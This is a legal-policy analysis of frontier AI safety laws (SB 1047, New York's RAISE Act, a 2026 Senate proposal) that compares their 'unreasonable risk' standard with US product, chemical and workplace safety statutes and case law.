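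A safer design for an AI model might exclude detailed papers on how to make viruses more contagious from its training data. Suppose removing the papers would cost $3 million, reduce the model's value for vaccine research by $4 million, and prevent $10 million of expected harm. The original design fails the test because the change would have prevented more expected harm than its total cost of $7 million.

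The test is closer to SB 1047's release ban than to its duty of care, since the test and the ban both concern the model. But many states require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, and a claim often fails without one. The release ban had no such requirement, so it could have applied to a model that nobody knew how to make safer.

*Barker* is also relevant to the complaint about proving a negative. Once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, a California manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Makers of ladders and lawnmowers have had that burden for decades. But courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, so someone injured by a model might have to sue for negligence instead and prove carelessness.

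### Vagueness and the attorney general's discretion

When the RAISE Act passed with a ban like SB 1047's, Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the act contained no examples, metrics or probability thresholds to explain "unreasonable risk". (The article also misreports the act's casualty threshold of 100 people as 100 million.) Jack Clark of Anthropic, which has generally supported regulation, called some of the act's key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

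The usual answer, that every business already has to take reasonable care, is only partly convincing. A supermarket can plan its cleaning without a legal limit on how many minutes a spill may stay on the floor, but it can learn from thousands of decided cases about falls. No court has decided a case about a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, and there will be very few if the laws work. Developers would have had to rely on guidance, one another's practices and their lawyers' guesses.

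SB 1047 would have reduced the uncertainty by requiring a developer to write its protocol in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. This would have turned a vague standard into definite rules for the developer's staff, although a court could still have found the rules too weak. The requirement would have helped more with the duty of care than with the ban, because a developer that followed a good protocol exactly might still have faced an argument about how much risk was left.

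A numerical limit, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of critical harm, would be clearly defined, but nobody can measure the chance that accurately. People would therefore argue about whether the estimate was correct instead of whether the risk was reasonable.

Reason Foundation also objected that the RAISE Act gave New York's attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. In SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*, a critic of SB 1047's August amendments had similarly asked who would evaluate reasonable care and whether it would be "a government board". Under both bills, as in most civil enforcement, the attorney general could choose whom to sue, but a court would decide whether the defendant had broken the law.

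The power to choose whom to sue still matters, because a company may give in to a threatened lawsuit that it would probably win, particularly if the suit would delay a product. After the August amendments, SB 1047 let the attorney general seek civil penalties only for a violation that caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings overstated this limit when it reported that the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The harm did not have to be critical, and the limit did not apply to injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. As Calvin pointed out, California law already reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury.

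These limits made abuse less likely but also weakened the bill. A developer that skipped a $5 million safeguard would have faced no penalty until harm occurred or was imminent.

### Strict liability and harms too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued that the standard of care itself was the problem. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, which discusses an earlier version of the bill, Weil (2024) proposed strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their models cause even if no one can prove they were careless. He reasoned that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably safe. If a disaster happens because no one had thought of the right safeguard, the attorney general will struggle to show that a reasonable developer would have used it. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, giving developers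 a reason to look for safeguards that no regulator or court has heard of.

Weil also raised the problem of harms that would bankrupt the company. A firm can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that point does not affect its decisions. Taken alone, this is a reason against strict liability, though people sometimes cite it in favour. The earlier model, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a $20 billion disaster and a $5 million safeguard that halves the chance, illustrates this if the company cares only about money and courts correctly recognise the safeguard as part of reasonable care.

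| Most the company can pay | What the safeguard saves it under a negligence rule | What the safeguard saves it under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $8 billion | $8 million | $4 million |
| $3 billion | $3 million | $1.5 million |

Buying the safeguard frees the company from liability under negligence, but only halves its chance of having to pay under strict liability. The company that can pay $8 billion would therefore buy the safeguard only under negligence. The company that can pay only $3 billion would not buy it under either rule.

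The result changes if the court does not know about the safeguard, perhaps because only the company's researchers have thought of it. Leaving it out is then not negligent, so adding it saves the company no money under a negligence rule. Strict liability still gives the company some reason to add it. Weil's argument is strong for new precautions and large companies, but weak for well-known precautions and small companies.

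Weil proposed two additions to deal with bankruptcy. Developers of potentially hazardous models would have to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would examine a release first. Courts would also award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that suggested a catastrophe had been likely, so that the company would pay for the larger risk while it still could. But no insurer or developer could pay for a pandemic that killed a million people, which would cost $13.7 trillion at the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million per death.

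SB 1047 allowed punitive damages under a section of California's Civil Code that requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness would not have been enough. The bill capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For the cheapest model covered, the cap was about $10 million. Weil criticised the link to training costs because a model's cost is a poor indicator of its danger.

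Existing law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "of common usage". Weil thought it clear that training a frontier model met the second condition. This is doubtful. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats gas mains and power lines as common because most households are connected to them, even though few companies run them. A court might apply the same reasoning to AI models.

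Weil replied to the worry about innovation by arguing that a model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable if its developer pays for the harm. This assumes that the developer collects most of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a year to its users and has an expected loss of $20 million, but competition keeps the developer's profit before damages to $15 million. The developer would withdraw the model under full strict liability, and society would lose a net $80 million a year. A negligence standard avoids this by not holding a careful developer liable, but it leaves the victims of unavoidable accidents without compensation.

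### How New York lost its release ban

People who had seen Governor Hochul's proposed changes to the RAISE Act told The American Prospect that she had crossed out the whole bill and substituted text much like California's SB 53. The substitution would have removed the bill's ban on deploying models that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", quoted in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), because SB 53 had no release ban. In New York, a governor can propose changes to a bill before signing it, and legislative leaders can accept or refuse them. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups had been urging the state to follow SB 53 more closely.

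The public argument for the change was uniformity. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) quoted the claim that if New York matched California, then "we've just created a national standard". The act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, gave a different explanation, warning the state not to "cave" to technology companies and venture capitalists, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. The two accounts are compatible, since the companies wanted uniform rules and preferred California's. Hochul does not appear to have published any specific objection to the words "unreasonable risk".

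The legislature won some things back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers must now describe in detail how they "handle" various risks, whereas Hochul's draft asked how they "approach" them. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, argued that the final deal went beyond SB 53 and proved that the California law was not a ceiling. The deal did go further on reporting and oversight, but a developer that completes the required disclosures can still release a model that the original act would have banned.

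### Weak plans under disclosure laws

In a statement quoted by Reason Foundation, Bores complained that no law required that AI companies have safety plans, "that they be reasonable, or that they are followed in practice". New York's amended law still does not require the plans to be reasonable. According to Axios, Hochul's draft cut a requirement for detailed safety standards that "reasonably reduce the risk of harm". Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* noted that developers would have to publish and review the results of their safety tests but would face no bar on release.

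The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the replacement, allows fines against a large developer for four things: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. The phrase "due care" appears only in the introductory findings, which describe the legislature's hopes and impose no duty.

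Suppose a developer announces that it will release any model with less than a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $20 billion disaster. Just below that limit, the expected loss is almost $200 million a year. A $5 million safeguard would halve that loss, but the developer states in its framework that it will not adopt the safeguard. If it publishes the framework honestly and follows it, none of the four grounds for a fine applies. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that the developer had broken its duty of care, but could have imposed a penalty only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

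A realistic danger is that developers will fill their frameworks with soft commitments, such as "we will consider appropriate mitigations". The penalties encourage this, because a developer can be fined for breaking a precise promise and can avoid that risk by promising little. New York's requirement for detail discourages vague commitments, but it is unclear how much detail a court would require.

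Supporters of disclosure can reply that a weak plan has consequences for the developer even if it is legal. Journalists, customers and competitors can read it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it cannot lower its standards quietly. An injured person could also use the published plan as evidence in a negligence suit. In the example, the plan would contain the developer's own admission that it knew of the safeguard and rejected it. These pressures are real, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and public criticism does not work on companies that don't care about it, which are the companies a release ban was meant for.

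### The Senate's duty of care in 2026

The idea of a binding duty returned to Congress in September 2026. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

The proposed duty is known only from aides and lobbyists who spoke anonymously to Reuters, and their descriptions do not quite match. Rozen's first account refers to a "goal of preventing" catastrophic risks. Read literally, that phrase concerns the developer's purpose, so a company could meet the duty by trying sincerely and failing. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described a duty to take "reasonable steps" to prevent harm,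 which is much closer to SB 1047's reasonable care. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable.

The enforcement powers would have been stronger than SB 1047's in one respect. Besides demanding proof of a developer's precautions, the commerce secretary could have sent government auditors to test its products, so a developer might have had to justify itself before anything went wrong. But the measure would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The reports did not make clear whether that included ordinary negligence suits. If it did, injured people could have lost a remedy they now have and gained only a duty that federal officials alone could enforce.

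Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test how useful the most powerful models are for cyberattacks and for making biological or nuclear weapons. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that she released a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat floated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

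On 14 September, President Trump said that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this as a sign that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. By the end of the month, Everett and Gold reported, it was unclear whether the negotiating senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

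## What "unreasonable risk" means in product safety statutes

SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable risk", but Congress has used the phrase since the 1960s in laws on cars, household goods, pesticides and industrial chemicals. These laws differ on whether a risk can be reasonable because the product is useful or the danger is expensive to remove. The pesticide law includes costs and benefits in its definition, while the chemicals law has, since 2016, required the regulator to ignore them when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

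### Consumer products

The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission to protect the public against "unreasonable risks of injury". The act defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, but it does not define "unreasonable". The House committee behind the bill wrote in its report that the commission would weigh the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the effect of a rule on the product's usefulness, cost and availability.

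Before the commission can issue a binding safety rule, the U.S. Code requires it to find, among other things, that:

- the rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury
- the expected benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to the costs
- the rule imposes the least burdensome requirement that adequately reduces the risk

Congress added the findings on costs and burden in 1981. A lawyer could argue that "unreasonable risk" does not itself include cost, because if it did, the separate findings would add nothing. The 1972 committee report supports the opposite reading, and Congress may just have wanted the commission to explain its reasoning. A "reasonable relationship" is also a looser test than a requirement that benefits exceed costs. A rule that cost $55 million and prevented $50 million of injuries might meet the looser test.

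Companies must also apply the phrase to their own products. The U.S. Code requires a company to tell the commission immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product "creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death". Under the commission's regulations, companies should consider how useful the product is, how severe and likely the injury is, and whether a safer design is feasible. Businesses have made this judgment for decades, which weakens the complaint that nobody could obey SB 1047's release ban. But a toaster company that is unsure can easily file a report, while SB 1047 would have required an unsure developer to hold back its model.

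The U.S. Code sets a stricter test for cots, high chairs and similar products for small children, directing the commission to aim for "the highest level of safety for such products that is feasible". The commission can therefore require safeguards on these products that it could not justify on others, such as ladders.

### Pesticides

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires manufacturers to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. According to EPA's summary of the law, the applicant must show that the pesticide, used as specified, will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The U.S. Code defines these effects to include any unreasonable risk to people or nature, and requires EPA to consider the pesticide's economic, social and environmental costs and benefits in judging that risk.

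A fairly dangerous pesticide can therefore stay on sale if it protects a valuable crop. But if a safer product that works equally well comes onto the market, the old pesticide's benefits shrink, and its risk may become unreasonable even though its toxicity hasn't changed.

A separate part of the definition covers residues in food, which must meet a health standard of "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result. EPA therefore weighs a pesticide's benefits against the risk to farm workers who spray it, but largely ignores those benefits when judging the risk to people who eat the crop. For pesticides that protect public health, EPA must weigh the risks against the diseases the pests carry, so an insecticide too dangerous for use on lawns might be acceptable against malarial mosquitoes.

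### Vehicles

The vehicle safety law dates from 1966. The U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. Bad brakes are an example of the first risk, and a weak seat belt is an example of the second.

The definition does not mention cost, but cost matters under a different provision, which requires safety standards to be "practicable". Carmakers must also recall vehicles with safety-related defects, and regulators do not have to produce a cost-benefit analysis first. A court could still consider expense when deciding what is unreasonable.

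In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) applied this law to software, advising carmakers that vulnerabilities in automated safety technology are safety-related defects if they pose an unreasonable risk.

### Industrial chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave EPA power to restrict or ban a chemical that presented "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". Like the consumer law, it did not define the phrase. The House committee's report described balancing the probability and severity of harm against the effect of regulation on the chemical's benefits to society.

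Two provisions in the old text (U.S. Code, 2011) supported that reading. EPA had to protect adequately against the risk "using the least burdensome requirements". It also had to publish a statement on the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes, and the rule's effects on the economy, small business and innovation. The Environmental Defense Fund (2015), a campaign group, described the law as requiring EPA to "formally balance" costs and other factors against the danger when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

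Both provisions concerned the rule that EPA would write, so the law could also have been read to judge a risk by its danger alone and consider cost later. In practice, EPA could not call a risk unreasonable until it knew what removing the risk would cost. Suppose a solvent killed ten people a year, a loss of $137 million at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. If the cheapest adequate restriction cost $1 billion a year, the risk would have counted as reasonable.

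After a federal court overturned EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, the agency abandoned the effort and hardly used its power to ban chemicals again (Cecot 2020, *Congress and the Stability of the Cost-Benefit Analysis Consensus*).

### The 2016 amendment

In 2016 Congress changed the meaning of "unreasonable risk" but kept the term. Under the current U.S. Code, EPA decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It must consider the general public and groups that are especially exposed or vulnerable, such as workers or pregnant women.

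Members of both parties blamed the old test for the slow pace of regulation. Cecot quotes Representative Rob Woodall, a Republican, who called cost-benefit analysis "far too high a bar" for protecting children, and Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, who wanted a decision "based purely on the risk". The chemical industry wanted a new law so that federal regulation would displace inconsistent state rules.

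With cost excluded, EPA considers how likely and severe the harm is, how many people face it and how good the evidence is. For cancer, it compares a person's lifetime risk with benchmarks, commonly 1 in 10,000 for workers and 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 for the general public. It treats these benchmarks as guides rather than fixed limits.

If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical until the chemical "no longer presents such risk". Cost then matters in two ways:

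- **Choice of restriction.** EPA must consider benefits, costs and cost-effectiveness as far as practicable, and Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome option. If a ban and a ventilation rule would both remove the unreasonable risk, EPA can choose the cheaper one. It cannot choose a still cheaper measure that leaves the risk in place.
- **Exemptions.** EPA can exempt a particular use for a limited time if the use is critical and has no feasible safer alternative, if compliance would significantly disrupt the economy, national security or critical infrastructure, or if the use has a substantial safety or health benefit over the alternatives.

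EPA followed this procedure for 1,3-butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* (2026) reports that the agency found potential unreasonable risks to workers in 11 industrial settings and put off considering economic impacts and the benefits of use until the rulemaking that must follow.

The U.S. Code also bars EPA from considering costs when it reviews a new chemical before anyone manufactures it. Like SB 1047's release ban, this review requires a decision before the product reaches the public. But EPA judges the chemical, whereas under SB 1047 the developer would have judged its own model and risked a lawsuit if it was wrong.

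### Changes to chemical reviews in 2025 and 2026

The ban on considering cost is in the statute, so EPA cannot remove it. The agency can change how it measures risk, and the Trump administration has proposed to do so. EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), a Biden administration rule, revised how the agency evaluates chemicals. According to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, EPA would make a single decision about each chemical and then identify the uses that contributed significantly to the risk. EPA had previously decided separately for each use.

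Marie (2025), president of the Center for Environmental Accountability, petitioned EPA in June 2025 to return to separate decisions. EPA's September 2025 proposal would do this and would also let the agency consider protective equipment. According to the National Law Review, the 2024 rule prohibits EPA from assuming that workers wear such equipment, and it is unclear how the agency would use information about it under the new rule. According to the article, a final rule was expected in 2026.

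Assumptions about protective equipment can decide whether a risk is unreasonable. Suppose a solvent gives unprotected workers a 5 in 10,000 lifetime chance of cancer, five times the usual benchmark. If EPA assumes that respirators remove 90 per cent of the exposure, and that the risk falls in proportion, the chance drops to 0.5 in 10,000, which is below the benchmark. The lower figure depends on workers actually wearing the respirators. A court applying SB 1047 would have faced a similar question about a model's refusal training or filters, which users sometimes find ways around.

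EPA is also reconsidering restrictions it has issued. Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* (2026) reports that a court case over the agency's carbon tetrachloride rule is on hold while EPA reconsiders the rule. In September 2025 EPA told the court that it expected to finish a replacement in 18 to 24 months. Congress may also change the act. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that committees in both houses have prepared discussion drafts, and that EPA's authority to collect fees is due to expire on 30 September 2026.

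### Benzene and cotton dust

The Supreme Court considered similar questions in two workplace safety cases, under a provision that does not use the phrase "unreasonable risk". The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible" when it sets limits on toxic substances. The Court had to decide how large a risk must be before OSHA can act, and whether cost can justify leaving the risk in place.

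In the benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court set aside an OSHA rule that cut the permitted concentration of benzene, a cause of leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, so before tightening the limit OSHA had to show that the existing one left a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, for example, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. OSHA has since used a risk of one in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as its guide to what is significant.

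A year later, in the cotton dust case, textile companies argued that OSHA should have compared the costs and benefits of its limits on the dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. The Court disagreed. It read "feasible" in the statute to mean "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already struck the balance by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection could be achieved. Once a risk is significant, OSHA must reduce it as far as the industry can manage, even if the cost exceeds the benefit.

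In a footnote to the same decision, the Court observed that Congress had used "unreasonable risk" in other laws, including the Consumer Product Safety Act, to mean a general balancing of costs and benefits, and that committee reports had explained this meaning.

### Imminent hazards

Most of these laws have a faster procedure for emergencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can ask a federal court to order the seizure or recall of a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury. Since 1990 the U.S. Code has made clear that the commission need not compare costs with benefits before it sues. This speeds up the decision to sue, but does not require the court to ignore cost when deciding whether the risk is unreasonable.

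For chemicals, the U.S. Code excludes cost from the definition of an imminent hazard. A risk is imminent if serious or widespread injury is likely before a final rule can protect against it. Since EPA may take three years to evaluate a chemical and two more to write the rule, with up to two years of extensions, an injury several years away can count as imminent. The pesticide law has a similar time test, but costs and benefits matter there because its definition of an imminent hazard includes "unreasonable adverse effects".

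### One product under six tests

Suppose 100,000 people regularly use a solvent spray, and its fumes kill four of them a year. The spray is worth $150 million a year more to its users than the next-best cleaner. A sealed applicator would prevent the deaths at a cost of $90 million a year, which the industry could afford. If each death is valued at $13.7 million, the expected loss is $54.8 million a year. Each user's chance of dying from the fumes is 1 in 25,000 a year, or about 1 in 560 over 45 years.

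The table applies each law's test to the same facts, although no real product falls under all these laws. The Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, excludes pesticides and vehicles.

| Test | Role of cost | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer products | A rule's benefits must bear a reasonable relationship to its costs | No rule, because the applicator costs $90 million and prevents $54.8 million of harm |
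| Pesticides | Part of the definition of unreasonable risk | Reasonable risk, because the spray's benefits exceed the harm |
| Vehicles | Absent from the definition, but standards must be practicable | Unclear, though a recall is likely if a defect releases the fumes |
| Chemicals before 2016 | Weighed in deciding whether the risk is unreasonable | Reasonable risk, so no restriction |
| Chemicals since 2016 | Ignored in judging the risk, considered in choosing the restriction | Unreasonable risk, so EPA requires the applicator, which costs less than a ban |
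| Workplace | Relevant only to feasibility | Significant risk, so OSHA requires the applicator |

If the applicator cost $30 million, the consumer law and the old chemicals law would support requiring it too. The tests differ most when a danger is serious but expensive to remove.

The two tests also differ if nobody knows how to make the spray safe. Under the current chemicals law, EPA would have to ban the spray, restrict its use severely or find grounds for an exemption. Under the pesticide test, the spray could stay on sale because it does more good than harm. SB 1047's ban could have raised the same problem.

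### Which meaning SB 1047 would have received

Federal statutes would not have bound a California court, but lawyers on both sides could have argued from them. The developer's lawyers would have wanted the court to count the model's benefits, and they had the better precedents. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older edition of a summary of American tort law, a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it. A court would probably have started from that definition, since SB 1047 took much of its language from negligence. The 2016 amendment supports the same reading, because Congress had to add words to exclude cost, and California's legislators did not add them when they wrote SB 1047 eight years later.

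The attorney general could have replied that the pesticide law shows how legislators write benefits into a definition, and that SB 1047's ban mentioned only the risk of critical harm. Both sides could therefore cite the bill's silence about benefits. The attorney general's stronger argument would have been that the bill was meant to prevent mass casualties. It would be strange if a developer could defend a serious chance of hundreds of deaths by pointing to the money other people saved on office work.

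The attorney general might also have argued, less convincingly, that because the duty of reasonable care already took cost into account, the ban must have meant something else. Both provisions could have involved balancing without duplicating each other, because the duty of care concerned the cost of each additional safeguard, while the ban could have required weighing the whole model's benefits against the risk that remained.

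A court could also have borrowed from the benzene case and read "unreasonable" as "significant", so that the ban covered any risk that was more than remote. The court would then not have had to put a value on the model, but nothing in the bill indicated how large a risk had to be to count as significant.

Balancing seems the most likely reading, mainly because of the phrase's history in negligence law, though a court would probably have weighed risks against benefits without dollar figures. The choice of reading could have decided a case. If the earlier model, with its 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster equivalent to about 1,460 deaths, were worth $100 million a year to its users, that benefit would be five times its expected loss, and a court that balanced would probably have allowed the release.

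A court that considered only the danger would have needed some other limit. The limits in chemical and workplace law would not have helped, because they apply to each person's chance of harm. Spread across 340 million Americans, the model's risk gives each person about a 1 in 5 million chance of death over 45 years, which would look negligible because it is well below even EPA's benchmark of 1 in a million. The court would have had to set its own limit on the probability of the disaster.

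## How much evidence courts required to call a risk unreasonable

Even after a regulator has decided what "unreasonable risk" means, it must show that a particular product poses one. Between 1978 and 2023, manufacturers went to court over federal safety rules on pool slides, lawnmowers, insulating foam, asbestos and window blinds. The regulators won most of the lawnmower case and lost the other four.

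The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, decided every case except the one on blinds. Both the consumer and the chemicals laws required it to decide whether "substantial evidence" supported the rule, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. This standard requires less than proof that the regulator is probably right, but it is stricter than the usual test, under which a court asks only whether an agency acted arbitrarily.

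### Pool slides

The first safety standard from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covered swimming pool slides. Adults who went down head first sometimes struck the bottom of the pool and broke their necks. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC*, the Fifth Circuit (1978) noted that the commission had found only 11 cases of paralysis in six years, with more than 350,000 slides in use. An industry body put the risk to slide users at about one in 10 million, lower than an average person's risk of death by lightning.

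Although the danger was remote, the judges thought paralysis so terrible that almost any measure that really promised to reduce it would be justified. But the commission had trouble showing that its measures would work. It required warning signs on new slides but never tested the signs. A member of the industry committee had spent two days testing an earlier version of the sign and reported that few readers did more than glance at it.

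The commission also recommended putting large slides in deeper water. Because children might drown there, it required a chain on the ladder to keep them off the slides. A consultant had tested the chain with his neighbours' children at his own pool. The commission's staff expected the standard to cost the industry 20 per cent of its sales over six years, but the public saw that estimate only after the comment period had closed. The court struck out the signs, the chain and the installation instructions.

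Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought it obvious that some first-time sliders would heed a warning. In his view, the commission lacked evidence only about cost. A rough calculation supports him. If each case of paralysis is valued the same as a death, which the Department of Transportation puts at $13.7 million, 11 cases in six years come to about $25 million a year, or $72 per slide. A sign that prevented one case in ten would be worth about $7 a year per slide, probably more than the sign costs. The signs were a bad idea only if they frightened away many buyers who would have used the slides safely, and the commission had no reliable evidence on that.

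### Lawnmowers

The Fifth Circuit's *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980) dealt with a much more common danger. The blades of walk-behind mowers injured about 77,000 people a year, and about 9,900 of them lost a finger or toe. The commission required shields, a warning label and a control that stopped the blade within three seconds after the user let go.

The commission estimated that these features added $35 to the price of a mower, or $4.40 for each year of its life. It put the cost of blade injuries at $6.35 per mower per year, excluding pain and suffering, and expected the features to prevent 83 per cent of that, or about $5.30. The estimated benefit therefore exceeded the cost by about 90 cents per mower per year. The court found the method sound and upheld nearly the whole standard.

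The court rejected one requirement, a test that a foot could not reach the blade through the mower's discharge chute. Only one of the 36 foot injuries in a non-random sample had happened at the chute, and the judges would not draw a statistical conclusion from a single injury.

But they did not demand an injury count for everything. The commission had no good record of accidents caused by weak shields, but everyone accepted that mowers needed shields, and a shield that broke would plainly expose the user's foot. The court upheld the strength test and approvingly quoted the view that it would be "primitive" to wait for people to lose limbs. It relied on experiments that timed how quickly volunteers could reach the blade for the three-second limit. So the commission could not use common sense to prove that the main danger existed, but once injury records had established it, the commission could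 settle the details by experiment and engineering judgment.

The court also said that even a very remote chance of an extremely severe injury can be an unreasonable risk, if the remedy works and does not make the product much more expensive or much less useful. For less severe injuries, the regulator has to show a higher likelihood. This principle would help anyone trying to regulate a small chance of a catastrophe.

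### Formaldehyde foam

In 1982 the commission banned a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde gas after workers pumped it into house walls. Nobody could identify a cancer that the foam had caused, so the commission relied on a computer model. The commission fed the model gas measurements from 1,164 homes and the results of one experiment, in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal tumours after breathing formaldehyde at an average of 14.3 parts per million. The average level in the homes was 0.08 parts per million. Using the model, the commission estimated a resident's extra lifetime risk of cancer at between zero and 51 in a million.

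In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit overturned the ban on foam insulation because the data were too poor for such an exact model of cancer risk. Of the 1,164 homes tested for formaldehyde, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the foam, so the readings probably overstated the usual level. The judges also thought that a single experiment on 240 rats left too large a margin of error, and that 20 more or fewer rats with tumours would have changed the risk estimate drastically.

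The manufacturers cited 11 studies of about 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, none of which had found a significant increase in cancer. These studies did not convince the court either. At a risk of 51 in a million, 10,000 people would be expected to have about half an extra case of cancer in total, which no study of that size could detect.

The foam also caused coughs, headaches and sore eyes. The judges agreed that residents' complaints pointed to "a real problem", but the complaints did not show how often it occurred. They held that a regulator must predict how likely an injury is, "at least in general terms", before calling the risk unreasonable.

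This requirement is reasonable, though the court applied it harshly. If every cancer were fatal and each life were valued at $13.7 million, preventing the risk would be worth about $700 per resident at the top of the model's range and nothing at the bottom. A ban that cost $300 per resident would be worthwhile only if the true risk were high enough in that range, so the commission needed some reason to think it was nearer the top. But the judges made little allowance for the decades it might take to collect better evidence about a rare cancer.

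The CPSC asked for a rehearing, citing significant factual and legal errors in the ruling. The U.S. Solicitor General then decided not to appeal, but wrote that he did not disagree with the merit of the ban, according to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*. The CPSC still considered the foam hazardous in October 1983 (CPSC, 1983). The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen in 2004, but that does not prove that the low levels in most insulated homes were dangerous.

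### Asbestos

EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 issued a three-stage ban on almost all products containing it. It estimated that the ban would cost between $450 million and $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted like future costs, which works out to $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life. The Department of Transportation now values preventing a death at $13.7 million, or about $5.4 million in 1989 prices, so by that measure the ban as a whole was worth its cost.

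The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) nevertheless threw out most of it. The judges went through the ban product by product, and four products looked very expensive:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
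| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, at a much lower cost per life than the rest of the ban. The average for the whole ban therefore made it hard to see that one measure was good and several were poor.

TSCA then still required EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that gave adequate protection. EPA had compared a complete ban with no further regulation, but had not worked out what milder measures would achieve. The court held that EPA should have started with the least burdensome option, such as a label, and calculated the costs and benefits of each step up to a ban.

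The brakes show why the comparison matters. EPA credited the ban on them with saving about 102 lives. Manufacturers argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure by up to 90 per cent. If they were right, and deaths fell in proportion, controls alone would have saved about 92 people, and the ten additional lives saved by a ban would have had to justify its extra cost.

EPA counted only the lives saved up to the year 2000, then used later ones, which it called "unquantified benefits", to justify the high cost of measures such as the pipe ban. The judges accepted that benefits nobody can measure may decide a close case, but they did not accept that an agency may stop counting early and treat the rest as a "trump card". They pointed out that a 20-year-old then starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after EPA's calculation ended.

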